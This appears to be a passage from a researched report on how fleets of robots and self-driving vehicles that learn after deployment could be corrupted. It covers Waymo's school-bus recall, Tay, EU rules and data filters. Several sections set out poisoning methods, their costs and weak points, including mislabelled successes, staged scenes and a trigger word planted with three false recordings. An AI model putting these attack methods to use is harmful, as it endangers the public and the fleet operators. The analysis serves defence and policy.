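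Pooling experience doesn't always help. With only eight robots, the same method made the policy worse at both packing phones and assembling stools. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have collected enough varied successes to match the ways the policy failed. More frequent updates didn't always help either. With 16 robots, sending out new weights every 100 training steps gave a 75% success rate, compared with 86.7% for every 500 steps.

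The three systems differ most in what they treat as a lesson and how much old data they keep:

| | SOP | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10 | 16 | up to 96 |
| Feedback signal | Interventions, with rewards in one version | Success or failure, plus interventions | Success or failure |
| Old data in the mix | 20–80% | about 50% | none |
| Length of main trial | 3 hours | 4 hours | about 7 hours, for 96 robots |
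| Test | 50 attempts at each task | Success rates for groceries, scores for each step of long tasks | 120 attempts on two other robots |

### Trained staff surrounded the fast learners

The trial with 96 robots ran from 10:37 to 18:30, and all the robots stopped between 12:00 and 13:00 because the operators were at lunch. While the robots ran, the operators watched for danger, judged every attempt and put the phones and boxes back in place. The robots completed 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. The researchers don't give the number of operators, but if judging an attempt and resetting the table took 30 seconds, that work alone would have kept twelve people constantly busy. A fault also interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average, and people had to make any hardware repairs.

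The papers on the three systems don't describe any members of the public handling the robots or giving them feedback. Some of the grocery tasks recreate a shop's shelves and freezers, but the researchers don't report customers shopping around the robots. The results show that a fleet can improve within hours when trained people correct it and label its work, but not what the same fleet would learn from strangers.

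None of these accounts describes a commercial fleet that updates its policy within minutes while working among the public. Waymo's and Tesla's cars operate among the public but are updated through slower releases, and AgiBot's robots learned quickly but in managed trials. That may change. Wang and colleagues write about robots in homes and shops that keep improving from use, and they list users' instructions and preferences among what such robots will need to adapt to. Our delivery company could already combine fast learning with public operation by connecting its pavement robots to a system like SOP.

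### What an open crowd could teach

A crowd could easily do the operators' work, because anyone who can watch a video can judge whether a robot has packed a phone. But if a company streamed its robots on Twitch and let viewers label each attempt, some viewers would try to teach the robots something stupid.

With Collective Experience Learning, mislabelling a success as a failure would do limited harm. It would remove a good recording and trigger a search that changed which successes the policy practised most, but the policy would still copy only movements from attempts that somebody had called a success. Mislabelling a failure as a success would be much worse, because it would add a botched attempt to the recordings that the policy copies. The next time a robot failed in the same way, the search for similar successes would find that attempt, and the policy would practise the mistake. A company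 could therefore let viewers report failures but have staff confirm every success.

That division would work less well with Learning While Deploying, which also learns from failures. Viewers who labelled successful attempts as failures could lower the estimated value of good movements. Having several viewers label each attempt would help against one prankster, but much less against a group like the 4chan users who shared instructions for baiting Tay.

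Letting viewers take control would be riskier still, because SOP treats a correction as behaviour to copy. Even well-meaning people often hesitate or jerk the controls as they take over, so Collective Experience Learning discarded the first moments of each intervention when training its starting policies. It also skipped the examples in each batch that the policy found hardest to fit, after 5–10% turned out to have unusually large errors. That might remove some sabotage, but the paper warns that a large error doesn't prove the human was wrong, since the correction may show the robot something new.

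On the three hardest tasks, interventions on a single robot sometimes made the policy worse. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A larger group of people would at least provide more variety, if enough of them were trying to help.

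## Slower retraining: what delay prevents and what it does not

A fleet that learns within minutes can pick up a bad habit within minutes. Slower retraining helps in two ways. It gives developers time to inspect the data before a model learns from it, and it makes attackers wait to see whether a trick works, so the trick is harder to refine and advertise. But if bad data passes the inspection, the delay also means that everyone discovers the problem later.

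### Four periods in the life of a bad update

Suppose some teenagers spend their afternoons teaching our delivery robots something stupid, and the recordings get into the training data. Four periods then matter:

- $a$, from the bad input to the release of a model trained on it
- $d$, from the release until the operator recognises that the model is at fault
- $b$, the time it takes to return every machine to an earlier version
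- $c$, the time it takes to remove the bad data and retrain

The public has to deal with the corrupted model for $d + b$, which doesn't include $a$, the delay before release. A longer $a$ therefore postpones the harm but doesn't shorten it, unless somebody uses the time to catch the bad data. It also gives the teenagers more time to add bad recordings, because they can continue for as long as $a + d$ before anyone has a reason to stop them.

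With batch retraining, $a$ depends partly on when a recording happens to be made. If the operator finalizes a new dataset every $P$ weeks and then needs $q$ weeks to train, test and release the model, a recording takes $q + P/2$ weeks on average to reach the released model. A recording made just before the cut-off takes only $q$ weeks.

### How long Waymo took to fix a fault with school buses

Companies seldom publish these times for corrupted training data, but US recall reports include some of them for other faults. A well-documented example is Waymo's recall of 3,067 driverless taxis for passing stopped school buses, which the company describes in a report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

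This happened because Waymo had changed how its software predicts what other road users will do, not because of poisoning. The new predictions interacted badly with an older feature that keeps taxis from blocking buses. A taxi would stop for a school bus, wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from first known event |
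|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release | −33 |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely | about −7 |
| 22 September | First known event | 0 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix | 38 |
| 5 November | First taxis receive the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | Last taxis receive the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall | 71 |

Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to get a fix onto every taxi, even though it owns the whole fleet and sent the fix outside its normal release schedule. More than two thirds of that time passed before Waymo decided to send it. The company's monitoring had picked up the 22 September event, but the company recognised it as the first of a series only after engineers looked into a rising number of such events in October.

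The fault was also rare. Waymo knows of 12 related traffic citations over about 50 days, or roughly one for every 12,800 days of driving by a single taxi. Many violations probably drew no citation, but even if there were ten times as many, a test fleet of 100 taxis would have needed about 13 days to come across one. A simulator could have found the fault sooner if somebody had thought to test that situation.

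Outsiders also missed the violations at first. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, bus drivers in Austin, Texas, hadn't reported any. The school district found them after an incident in Georgia prompted it to review video from its buses.

Solving the problem may have taken longer than the 56 days. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). Some of the taxis in those five cases may not yet have received the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that a missing update can't explain. The taxi stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about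 whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past.

Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

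### Tay, a fast robot fleet and a slow vehicle fleet

The table compares Tay with two imaginary fleets. One is a robot fleet that learns about as fast as the robots in *SOP*, where new weights arrive within seconds to tens of seconds. The other is a vehicle fleet that gets a new model every six weeks.

| | Tay | Fast robot fleet | Slow vehicle fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to release ($a$) | Seconds, for dictated posts | 5 minutes (assumed) | 7 weeks (assumed) |
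| Release to detection ($d$) | Unknown | 10 minutes with staff watching, 12 hours without (assumed) | 38 days (from Waymo's recall) |
| Rollback ($b$) | Unknown; Microsoft switched Tay off | 5 minutes (assumed) | 18 days (from Waymo's recall) |
| Cleaning and retraining ($c$) | Still unfinished after a week | 11 hours (assumed) | 5 weeks (assumed) |
| Public exposure ($d + b$) | A little over 4 hours | 15 minutes or about 12 hours | 8 weeks |

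For Tay, the exposure period runs from when users discovered "repeat after me" to the last tweet. If users only dictated the offensive tweets, there was no bad training data to remove, and the last period was just the time Microsoft needed to repair the program.

The 11 hours for the robots are made up of an assumed eight hours to find the bad recordings and three to repeat a training session as long as SOP's. The seven weeks for the vehicles are made up of an assumed four weeks for training, testing and release, plus an average wait of three weeks for a recording. Cleaning takes one week, followed by another four weeks for training, testing and release. The 38 days are counted from Waymo's first known event, not from the release. The 18 days are the time Waymo needed to validate and install a new fix, and going back to an old version might be quicker.

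On these figures, the slow fleet exposes the public to a corrupted model for far longer than the fast one, partly because the two fleets in the table have different kinds of fault. Staff can see within ten minutes that a robot has started throwing parcels, but not that it misbehaves once in 12,800 days of work. A fleet of 300 delivery robots would take about 43 days to show a fault that rare once, however quickly the robots learned. If they received a new policy every ten minutes, the operator would have released about 6,000 more versions by then.

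Fast updating therefore shortens exposure to a fault only when the fault is easy to see or an operator knows what to look for. For a rare fault, it mostly complicates the update history.

### Does anyone use the extra time?

A slower schedule doesn't give a company more reviewers. If its staff can check 1% of what the robots record, retraining every month instead of every day delays the use of the other 99% but doesn't get any more of it checked.

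Waiting lets staff see patterns they would miss in a single day's data. Shouting teenagers surrounding a robot once is unremarkable, but if it happens on the same corner every Friday for a month, it looks like a campaign. If a method for confusing the robots appears on a public forum, the operator may also read about it before the next dataset is final.

Some tests also take too long for a fleet that updates quickly. The 50 laundry tests in *SOP* could take up to 500 seconds each, or nearly seven hours for one robot. *SOP* also reports running laundry folding and box assembly for more than 36 hours to check that performance didn't decline. An operator could run both sets of tests before a monthly release, but not before an update that reaches the robots in under a minute. Using more robots would shorten the first set but not the endurance runs.

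Even a long test can miss a fault. If a corrupted policy fails in 1% of attempts, 50 attempts have only a 39% chance of including a failure:

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

A tester who did see one failure would probably take it for bad luck.

Frequent updates can also make a gradual decline hard to see, because each change can be too small to notice. Suppose the operator rejects a new policy only if its success rate is more than one percentage point below the previous version's. The policy could then lose half a point in each of twenty updates, pass every time, and end up ten points worse. With an update every ten minutes, this would take less than three and a half hours. The operator would catch the decline by also comparing each new version with a fixed one from last month.

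Small updates, however, make a sudden fault easier to trace because less has changed. When a release combines six weeks of data with several program changes, engineers have many more possible causes to check.

A long interval also does not guarantee that people will act on what they find, since OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some testers had doubts.

### Attackers who have to wait

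Tay's attackers saw results within seconds. Anyone who doubted the instructions on 4chan could test them by typing "repeat after me" to Tay, and every success produced a screenshot that might attract more people.

Slow retraining would make this kind of cooperation much harder because it delays every round of trial and error. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers need twenty tries on average to find something that works, and that they wait for each result before changing their approach. If a result takes ten seconds, they need a little over three minutes. If it takes five minutes, they need 100 minutes, and if it takes seven weeks, they need about 2.7 years.

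The attackers would also have trouble telling whether a taxi brakes differently because of them, since the fleet's behaviour will have changed for many reasons after seven weeks. It is hard to recruit a crowd to stand on a certain corner every day if the organisers can only say that some cars might behave strangely in two months.

A large group of attackers can avoid some of the wait for retraining by trying many attacks at once, although it still has to work out which one succeeded. Attackers who can get a similar model can also practise on it, so that they need the real fleet only for the final attempt.

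Slower retraining does little against people who can wait for results. The companies that tried to plant advertisements in AI assistants' memories were content to profit months later, and a firm that wanted a competitor's robots to perform badly might be just as patient. Delay does even less against ordinary users who vote for flattering answers, because they vote for what they like and aren't trying to achieve anything by it.

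Slower retraining wouldn't discourage people who provoke a robot to see its immediate reaction. Teenagers who jump in front of a delivery robot see it stop at once, and that may be all they want. They could keep doing it for weeks because it is funny, and the recordings would accumulate as bad training data whether or not anybody had thought about retraining.

Slow retraining probably protects best against crowds like the one that attacked Tay, which wanted an immediate and visible result. This is an inference from how the attack spread. A proper test would compare the same group's success against a model that updates quickly and one that updates slowly.

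### An old model can learn the same lesson again

A rollback leaves the bad recordings in the dataset, so the next round of training can bring the bad behaviour back.

In a fleet that retrains quickly, an operator who restored yesterday's policy on the robots but left a central training computer like SOP's running would soon see the corrupted policy return. For the rollback to last, the operator also has to stop the training, or at least stop sending new weights to the robots.

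The operator also has to decide how far to roll back. The version before the first complaint may already be corrupt, because a fault can go unnoticed for some time. A fleet that runs unwatched for 12 hours with an update every ten minutes goes through 72 versions. If the fault persists once it appears, the operator can test the middle version, discard half the candidates and repeat, which takes about seven tests. If the fault shows up only rarely, each test might take days.

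Finding the bad recordings can be harder still, because the operator knows what the model is doing wrong but not which recordings caused it. The simplest solution is to discard everything from the suspicious period. The fast fleet might lose half a day of experience that way. In the slow fleet, bad data could have been arriving for the seven weeks before the release and the 38 days after it, so the operator would have to discard or search through 87 days of driving.

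Operators don't always choose a rollback, which would also undo improvements. Waymo's older software hadn't shown the problem with school buses, but the company installed a new fix instead of returning to the older version. The recall report doesn't give the reason. Austin ISD demanded a more limited step, that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. A partial stop like this can protect people while engineers are still looking for the cause.

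### Rules for systems that learn after sale

The current text of Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must have measures to deal with such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a feedback loop can shift the data a model receives away from the data it was trained on, as when the delivery robot avoids a street and so stops recording it.

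Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, meaning attacks that try to manipulate the training data. "Resolve" presumably means that a rollback isn't enough if the poisoned data remains. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

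There may be a gap between Article 15(4) and Article 15(5). Teenagers who jump in front of a robot for fun aren't trying to manipulate its training data, so it is doubtful that this counts as an attack under Article 15(5). The robot's own outputs may not have caused their behaviour either, which would put it outside Article 15(4). Article 15(4) fits flattery better, because a flattering model's own answers attract the votes it learns from.

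The Act doesn't set a minimum delay before a model learns from new data. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Learning that the provider planned from the start could therefore continue at any speed, as long as the system still met the other requirements. The Act relies more on monitoring after sale, which its preamble, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

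These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to National Law Review, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An ordinary chatbot like Tay would not normally count as high-risk.

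Many robots will get equivalent rules through machinery law. The amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly memorandum, these will cover only AI that performs safety functions or could endanger people if it fails. A delivery robot's driving policy probably qualifies, but a program that chooses its greeting doesn't.

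Road vehicles belong to the same group and have their own rules, many from the United Nations. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It requires audited safety management throughout a system's life, with monitoring and reporting after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect on the date it specifies, except in countries that reject it or choose not to apply it then.

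Older UN rules on related matters include Regulation 155 on cyber security and Regulation 156 on software updates, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs. New weights reach a car as a software update, so Regulation 156 presumably applies to them however the manufacturer trained the model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver, has been in force since 22 September 2024 and has sections on monitoring and on identifying the software in use.

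In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If countries adopt this, manufacturers will have to prepare for a rollback or shutdown in advance. The United States has not joined the agreement behind the numbered UN regulations, and Waymo's taxis there remain subject to American recall law. Waymo decided on its school bus recall 15 days after the last taxi received the fix.

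## What staged experience costs and how much influence it buys

Anyone could send Tay a false example by typing for a few seconds. To give a delivery robot a false experience, somebody usually has to go and stand in front of it, so attacking a fleet from a public street takes a lot of time and effort. It takes much less for a customer with a robot at the front door, and in some fleets a single robot can supply a large part of what the policy learns about its task.

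### The price of one false example

Many attempts never reach training, so an attacker should care about the cost per accepted example:

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one attempt and $p$ is the chance that it gets into the training data. The cost includes people's time, objects, travel and legal risk (the chance of a penalty times its size).

These estimates assume that an hour of anyone's time is worth $18. Typing a message to a chatbot takes ten seconds, or 5 cents. Staging a scene on a street takes two people half an hour each, including the journey, or $18. Fares and props add $7, and a 1% chance of a $1,000 penalty adds $10, for a total of $35. A customer who stages something at home when the delivery robot arrives spends two minutes, or 60 cents. A driver who takes over from a self-driving car for no good reason on the way to work spends perhaps ten seconds, or 5 cents.

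| Attempt | Cost of attempt | Chance of reaching training | Cost per accepted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to a chatbot | $0.05 | 10% | $0.50 |
| Customer's scene at home | $0.60 | 10% | $6 |
| Driver's needless takeover | $0.05 | 0.1% | $50 |
| Scene on a public street | $35 | 1% | $3,500 |

The chances of acceptance are guesses, because companies don't publish them, and a chance ten times higher would make an accepted example ten times cheaper. The driver's chance is low because Tesla records much more than it can use. On these assumptions, supplying a tenth of a set of 10,000 examples would cost $500 through a chatbot and $3.5 million on the street. A crowd like Tay's could easily afford the $500.

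Physical data isn't always expensive, though. 凤凰网科技's *机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元* (2026) quotes a Chinese data dealer who puts the price of ordinary single-camera footage for training robots at 15 to 20 yuan (about $2 to $3) an hour. If the filmed task takes two minutes, one example costs less than 10 cents, close to the price of typing a message. The street scene is expensive mostly because of the journey, the legal risk and the low chance that anybody will use the result.

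Honest sellers also have trouble getting their data accepted. A data company's chairman interviewed in *机器人低质数据泛滥* (彭, 2026) said that a buyer of a million hours of robot training data could use only 10% to 20% of it. At 15 to 20 yuan an hour, such a buyer would pay 75 to 200 yuan for each usable hour. This is only a rough illustration, because the price and the acceptance rate come from different reports and may not describe the same kind of footage.

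### Legal risk and the chance of being filmed

A Waymo taxi has more than a dozen cameras, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), so anyone who stages a scene in front of one also gives the company a picture of themselves, unless the scene doesn't need a person in it, such as a traffic cone left in the road.

A man in Denver who keeps attacking Waymo's taxis has not yet been charged, although police have photos and video of him. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police link him to at least 30 incidents since the service opened there in September 2026. He blocks the taxis with his Toyota and traffic cones, then throws eggs at them. Police traced the Toyota to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers, but the district attorney's office doubted that he had committed a crime, because he had done no damage.

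He may still face legal action. The same office told reporters that it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would look for a legal way to stop him (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Companies can also sue, as Waymo did against two people in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, according to Westword.

The assumed 1% chance of a penalty could easily be too high or too low. Without any legal risk, the street scene would cost $25 instead of $35, which changes little. If the chance of a $1,000 penalty were 10%, the scene would cost $125, or $12,500 per accepted example. The law may deter people more than these sums imply, since most people would rather lose $100 than be questioned by the police.

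### When staging is cheap

The table counts each street scene once, but many vehicles might record the same scene. Suppose twenty robotaxis pass a strange arrangement of cones, and each recording has an independent 1% chance of reaching training. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

which would cut the cost of getting the scene accepted from $3,500 to about $190. The chances probably aren't independent, because the same program judges all twenty recordings and is likely to treat them alike. If it rejects them all, the extra vehicles have gained the attacker nothing. If it accepts them all, the attacker gets twenty examples for $35, although they are near-copies and may teach the policy little more than one would.

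Customers don't have to travel or recruit anyone, and nobody outside the household has to see what they do. Refusing a parcel for a silly reason is also hardly a crime. But the company knows the customer's name and address, while Tangermann reports that the man in Denver is still unidentified.

A robot that lives with its owner would be an even easier target, because the owner could repeat a scene all day. In the main trial in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot completed about 102 attempts in just under seven hours. An owner who staged that many attempts in seven hours would use $126 worth of time, or about $1.24 per attempt if none were rejected.

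Companies also search for rare events, which people produce when they stage something odd. If oddness raised a street scene's chance of selection from 1% to 10%, an accepted example would cost $350 instead of $3,500. *SOP* might also use the odd recording more heavily, since its formula gives more weight to new data that the policy predicts badly. However, the increase applies to all the new data for the task, including recordings that nobody staged.

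Some attackers may not need to stage anything. 凤凰网科技 describes data passing through several layers of subcontractors, and collectors who strap two phones together with a rubber band to keep a second copy to sell. A robot company that buys such footage may not know who filmed it. Some robot makers now check whether they already own a recording before they pay for it. This would catch resold footage, but not a new recording of something false.

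People can also contribute recordings to free datasets that many robot developers share. Bühler and Schutera (2026) point out in *!Imperio, smolVLA* that an attacker could alter existing recordings in these datasets without owning a robot. The cost of staging experience protects a fleet best when the operator trains only on its own robots' recordings and those robots work in public.

### How much one robot can contribute

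If ten robots do the same task under *SOP* and contribute equally, its 80% limit on new data means that each can supply at most 8% of the task's samples. The 20% minimum means that each supplies at least 2%. More generally, if $n$ robots share a task and the fleet has $M$ tasks, one robot's largest possible shares are

$$\text{share of its task} = \frac{0.8}{n}, \qquad \text{share of all samples} = \frac{0.8}{nM}$$

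In the main trial, the ten robots were divided among three tasks, so each could supply more than 8% of the samples for its own task. Each of the three laundry robots could supply up to 27% of the laundry samples, and each of the four grocery robots up to 20% of the grocery samples. A robot working alone on a task could supply 80% of that task's samples. Because training gives every task equal weight, a laundry robot could supply up to 8.9% of all the samples and a grocery robot up to 6.7%.

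The first new laundry recording can make up as much as 80% of the laundry samples, because it is briefly the only new laundry data. Once fifty recordings of equal length have arrived, its share is at most 1.6%. *SOP* sends out new weights so often that a bad first recording could affect the robots before much else arrives to correct it. An operator could avoid this by waiting for a few dozen recordings before starting training.

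One robot has much less influence in a fleet of 96. In the main trial of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the average robot supplied about 1% of the attempts. The least productive robot completed 45 attempts, or 0.5%, and the most productive completed 222, or 2.3%. Their influence differed less than their attempt counts, because training draws short sequences of movements from the recordings, and a robot that finishes quickly records fewer sequences per attempt.

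People can also influence that system through failures, because failures determine which successes the policy practises most. Someone who repeatedly made robots fail at the same step could change what the whole fleet practises without supplying any samples for it to copy. If the successes are genuine, the main harm is that the policy gets less practice at everything else.

The search can also multiply the influence of one robot's successes. A sequence's priority fades by 12% with each search and rises by 1 when a search finds all of it. If a fraction $f$ of searches do so, the priority averages about

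$$\frac{f}{1-0.88} \approx 8.3f$$

in the long run. Suppose one robot supplied 1% of the sequences, but the searches find them ten times as often as other robots' sequences. That robot's share of the training samples becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.01}{10 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 9\%$$

This could happen innocently, for example if the robot has the only table where the charger is hard to reach. It becomes dangerous if some of the successes are mislabelled failures, especially in an unusual situation with few successes on record. The search takes the closest matches available and gives a poor match as much priority as a good one. For a lasting effect, an attacker would still have to keep supplying false successes as old ones dropped out of the rolling window.

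### A small share of samples can have a large effect, or none

A robot that supplies 8% of the samples may have more or less than 8% of the influence on the fleet's behaviour, depending on the situation. A policy chooses its actions according to what it senses, so the examples that most resemble the current situation matter most.

Suppose our delivery company trains its policy on 1,000 samples, and in ten of them a robot stops for no good reason. If those ten show ordinary pavement, and 490 genuine samples do too, the false ones make up 2% of the examples of that situation, and the robots will probably keep driving. But if the ten show somebody in a yellow jacket, and only five genuine samples do, then two thirds of the yellow-jacket examples show a robot stopping. The robots may well start stopping for people in yellow jackets, even though the false samples are still only 1% of the dataset.

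The robot also has to record whatever it is supposed to react to. 彭 describes an experiment in which operators made a robot pick up a block that they could see but its cameras couldn't. A model trained on those recordings moved correctly about half the time, which is close to chance. When the operators first looked at the scene from the robot's viewpoint, the resulting model was right every time. Similarly, if a delivery robot doesn't record sound, teenagers who stop it by shouting at a person beside it may teach it to stop at random.

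Rare mistakes can still ruin a long task. A policy that makes a wrong movement 1% of the time will make at least one in 63% of attempts that take 100 movements, if the mistakes are independent:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A robot may recover from many of its mistakes. It can pick up a phone it has dropped on a table, for example, but has less chance to correct itself after driving off a kerb.

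Bühler and Schutera added only three false recordings to 320 genuine ones and made a robot arm fail every time its instructions contained a chosen word. At the prices in the table, three accepted street scenes would cost $10,500, which is too much for most pranksters but not for a business that wants to damage a competitor. However, Bühler and Schutera edited files, so they had exact control over the recorded movements, which nobody staging a street scene has. They also tested only one small robot on one task. Even without any false recordings, the chosen word cut the arm's success rate from about 50% to 28%, so the arm was already easy to confuse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* that existing attacks of this kind on robot policies typically needed a high proportion of false data.

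Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that a larger fleet would protect against false recordings by diluting them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden response to a trigger phrase in models of very different sizes. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If robot policies learn in the same way, doubling the fleet would halve an attacker's share of the data without making the attack any harder. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the result holds for robots. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, so a fleet that keeps learning from genuine experience may partly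 recover by itself.

### Who would want to teach a fleet something false?

Most people who interfere with robotaxis want an immediate result. Herger (2026) writes in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that people jump in front of driverless cars to test them, some of them late at night and drunk. They have no obvious interest in how the car will drive later.

Protesters who disable robotaxis have had an audience too. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that in 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed in a TikTok video that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a robotaxi. A physical trick can therefore spread as the instructions for baiting Tay did, although this video works because viewers see the car stuck.

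People who want to hurt a company can also vandalize its vehicles, which does certain damage the same day, while a staged lesson might do none. Fortune (2025) reported vandalism of Waymo's taxis during protests in Los Angeles and put the price of each vehicle at $150,000 to $200,000. Tangermann suggests that the man in Denver may resent driverless taxis because they compete with human drivers. His seven egg attacks in October cost Waymo roughly $2,000, according to a company representative, or nearly $300 each. Stumpf instead reports $2,000 as the most that Waymo has to pay to clean the cars.

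An attacker would need more patience than someone corrupting a chatbot, and a reason to care about the fleet's later behaviour. A competitor might have such a reason. So might a resident who is tired of delivery robots and blocks every one that comes down the street, hoping the company's robots will learn to go another way. The resident doesn't need an audience and would be happy if nobody found out why the robots stopped coming.

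Workers who supply training data may have the strongest motive to corrupt it. Hadid and Khandekar (2026), in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, report that factory workers in India are wearing cameras to record how they do their jobs, so that robots can be trained to take over. These workers could corrupt the data just by doing the job badly, without having to travel or arrange a scene. Because the company has already chosen to film them, they are also much more likely than a passer-by to get into the training data. Having a motive doesn't mean that anybody has acted on it, and a worker who did the job badly might be sacked long before a robot was ready.

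Outsiders normally can't see whether a robot has uploaded a recording, let alone whether the company has trained on it. A stager who doesn't know $p$ can't tell whether an accepted example costs $35 or $3,500. Most people would presumably give up after ten scenes without any visible result.

### No documented case so far

Two searches of news reports and one of research papers, in early December 2026, found no documented case of people corrupting the training of a robot or vehicle fleet by staging events. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the searches were few and a company might not notice or publicise such an attack. Researchers may not have looked hard either. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, called data poisoning of AI agents and robots "underexplored".

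The Denver egg attacks are probably the closest thing to a test of whether staged experience changes how vehicles drive. One man has put dozens of taxis into a situation that hardly ever occurs otherwise, and Waymo looks for unusual or poor driving to train on. Neither Stumpf nor Tangermann mentions any effect on how the taxis drive. Even if Waymo selected recordings of the attacks for training, its taxis would learn responses generated by its own programs. Waymo could check whether it used any by searching its training data for recordings from the times and places of the attacks.

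## Selecting and labelling data: what a curated pipeline catches

A staged scene can corrupt a fleet only if the operator trains on it, and operators discard most of what their machines record. The best evidence on how well operators could keep hostile examples out comes from chatbots, because researchers can plant bad examples and measure the damage. Filters that track who supplied each example have worked fairly well for chatbots, but they are harder to apply to robots and vehicles, where a misleading example can be an accurate recording of a real event.

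### Scoring messages and the people who send them

In August 2022, Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website so that it could train later versions on people's conversations with it. Tay's filters only had to block bad replies, but Meta also had to keep bad examples out of the training data.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of doing this when teaching a program to recognise offensive messages. Simulated users supplied 200 messages, about ten each, and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The messages came from an existing dataset, so the researchers knew the right labels. In the main test, half the users were honest "helpers", and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

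The simplest filter checks each example separately. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all parts but one, and compares the model's predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. After doing this for every part, it removes the examples whose labels differ from the predictions. A stricter filter removes everything from any user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. The researchers also combined the two, removing all data from the worst users and only the suspicious examples from everyone else.

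Their "soft" per-user method gives each example $x$ a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(U(x)\setminus x), \qquad f(x) = yp + (1-y)(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and $p$ is the model's estimate of the chance that the message is unsafe, so $f$ is the probability the model gives to the label the user chose. $U(x)\setminus x$ means the same user's other examples, and $g$ is their average $f$. The method removes any example whose score is below a threshold. With $\alpha = 1$, the user's record doesn't count at all. (The paper says this happens at $\alpha = 0$, which contradicts its own formula.)

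Suppose a user labels a borderline joke safe and the model gives that label a 60% chance of being correct. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, the joke scores 0.75 and stays in the training data if the user's other labels average 0.9. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.4 and the method removes it.

The table gives the error rates after training. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time on this measure.

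| Filter | Helpers only | 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% |
| Soft per-user method | 4% | 15% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolling | 4% | 8% |

Removing whole users worked less well than removing single examples because even the trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. Removing both worked best, but only 54% of what that filter discarded was trolling. Losing that much good data is a serious problem with 200 examples. A vehicle fleet that records far more than it can use could discard some good recordings of ordinary driving with little harm, but not recordings of rare events.

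The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who supplied only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter, and the three filters that used people's records raised it to between 28% and 38%. The researchers suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, which a model needs in order to recognise the wrong labels.

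### What happened when the public arrived

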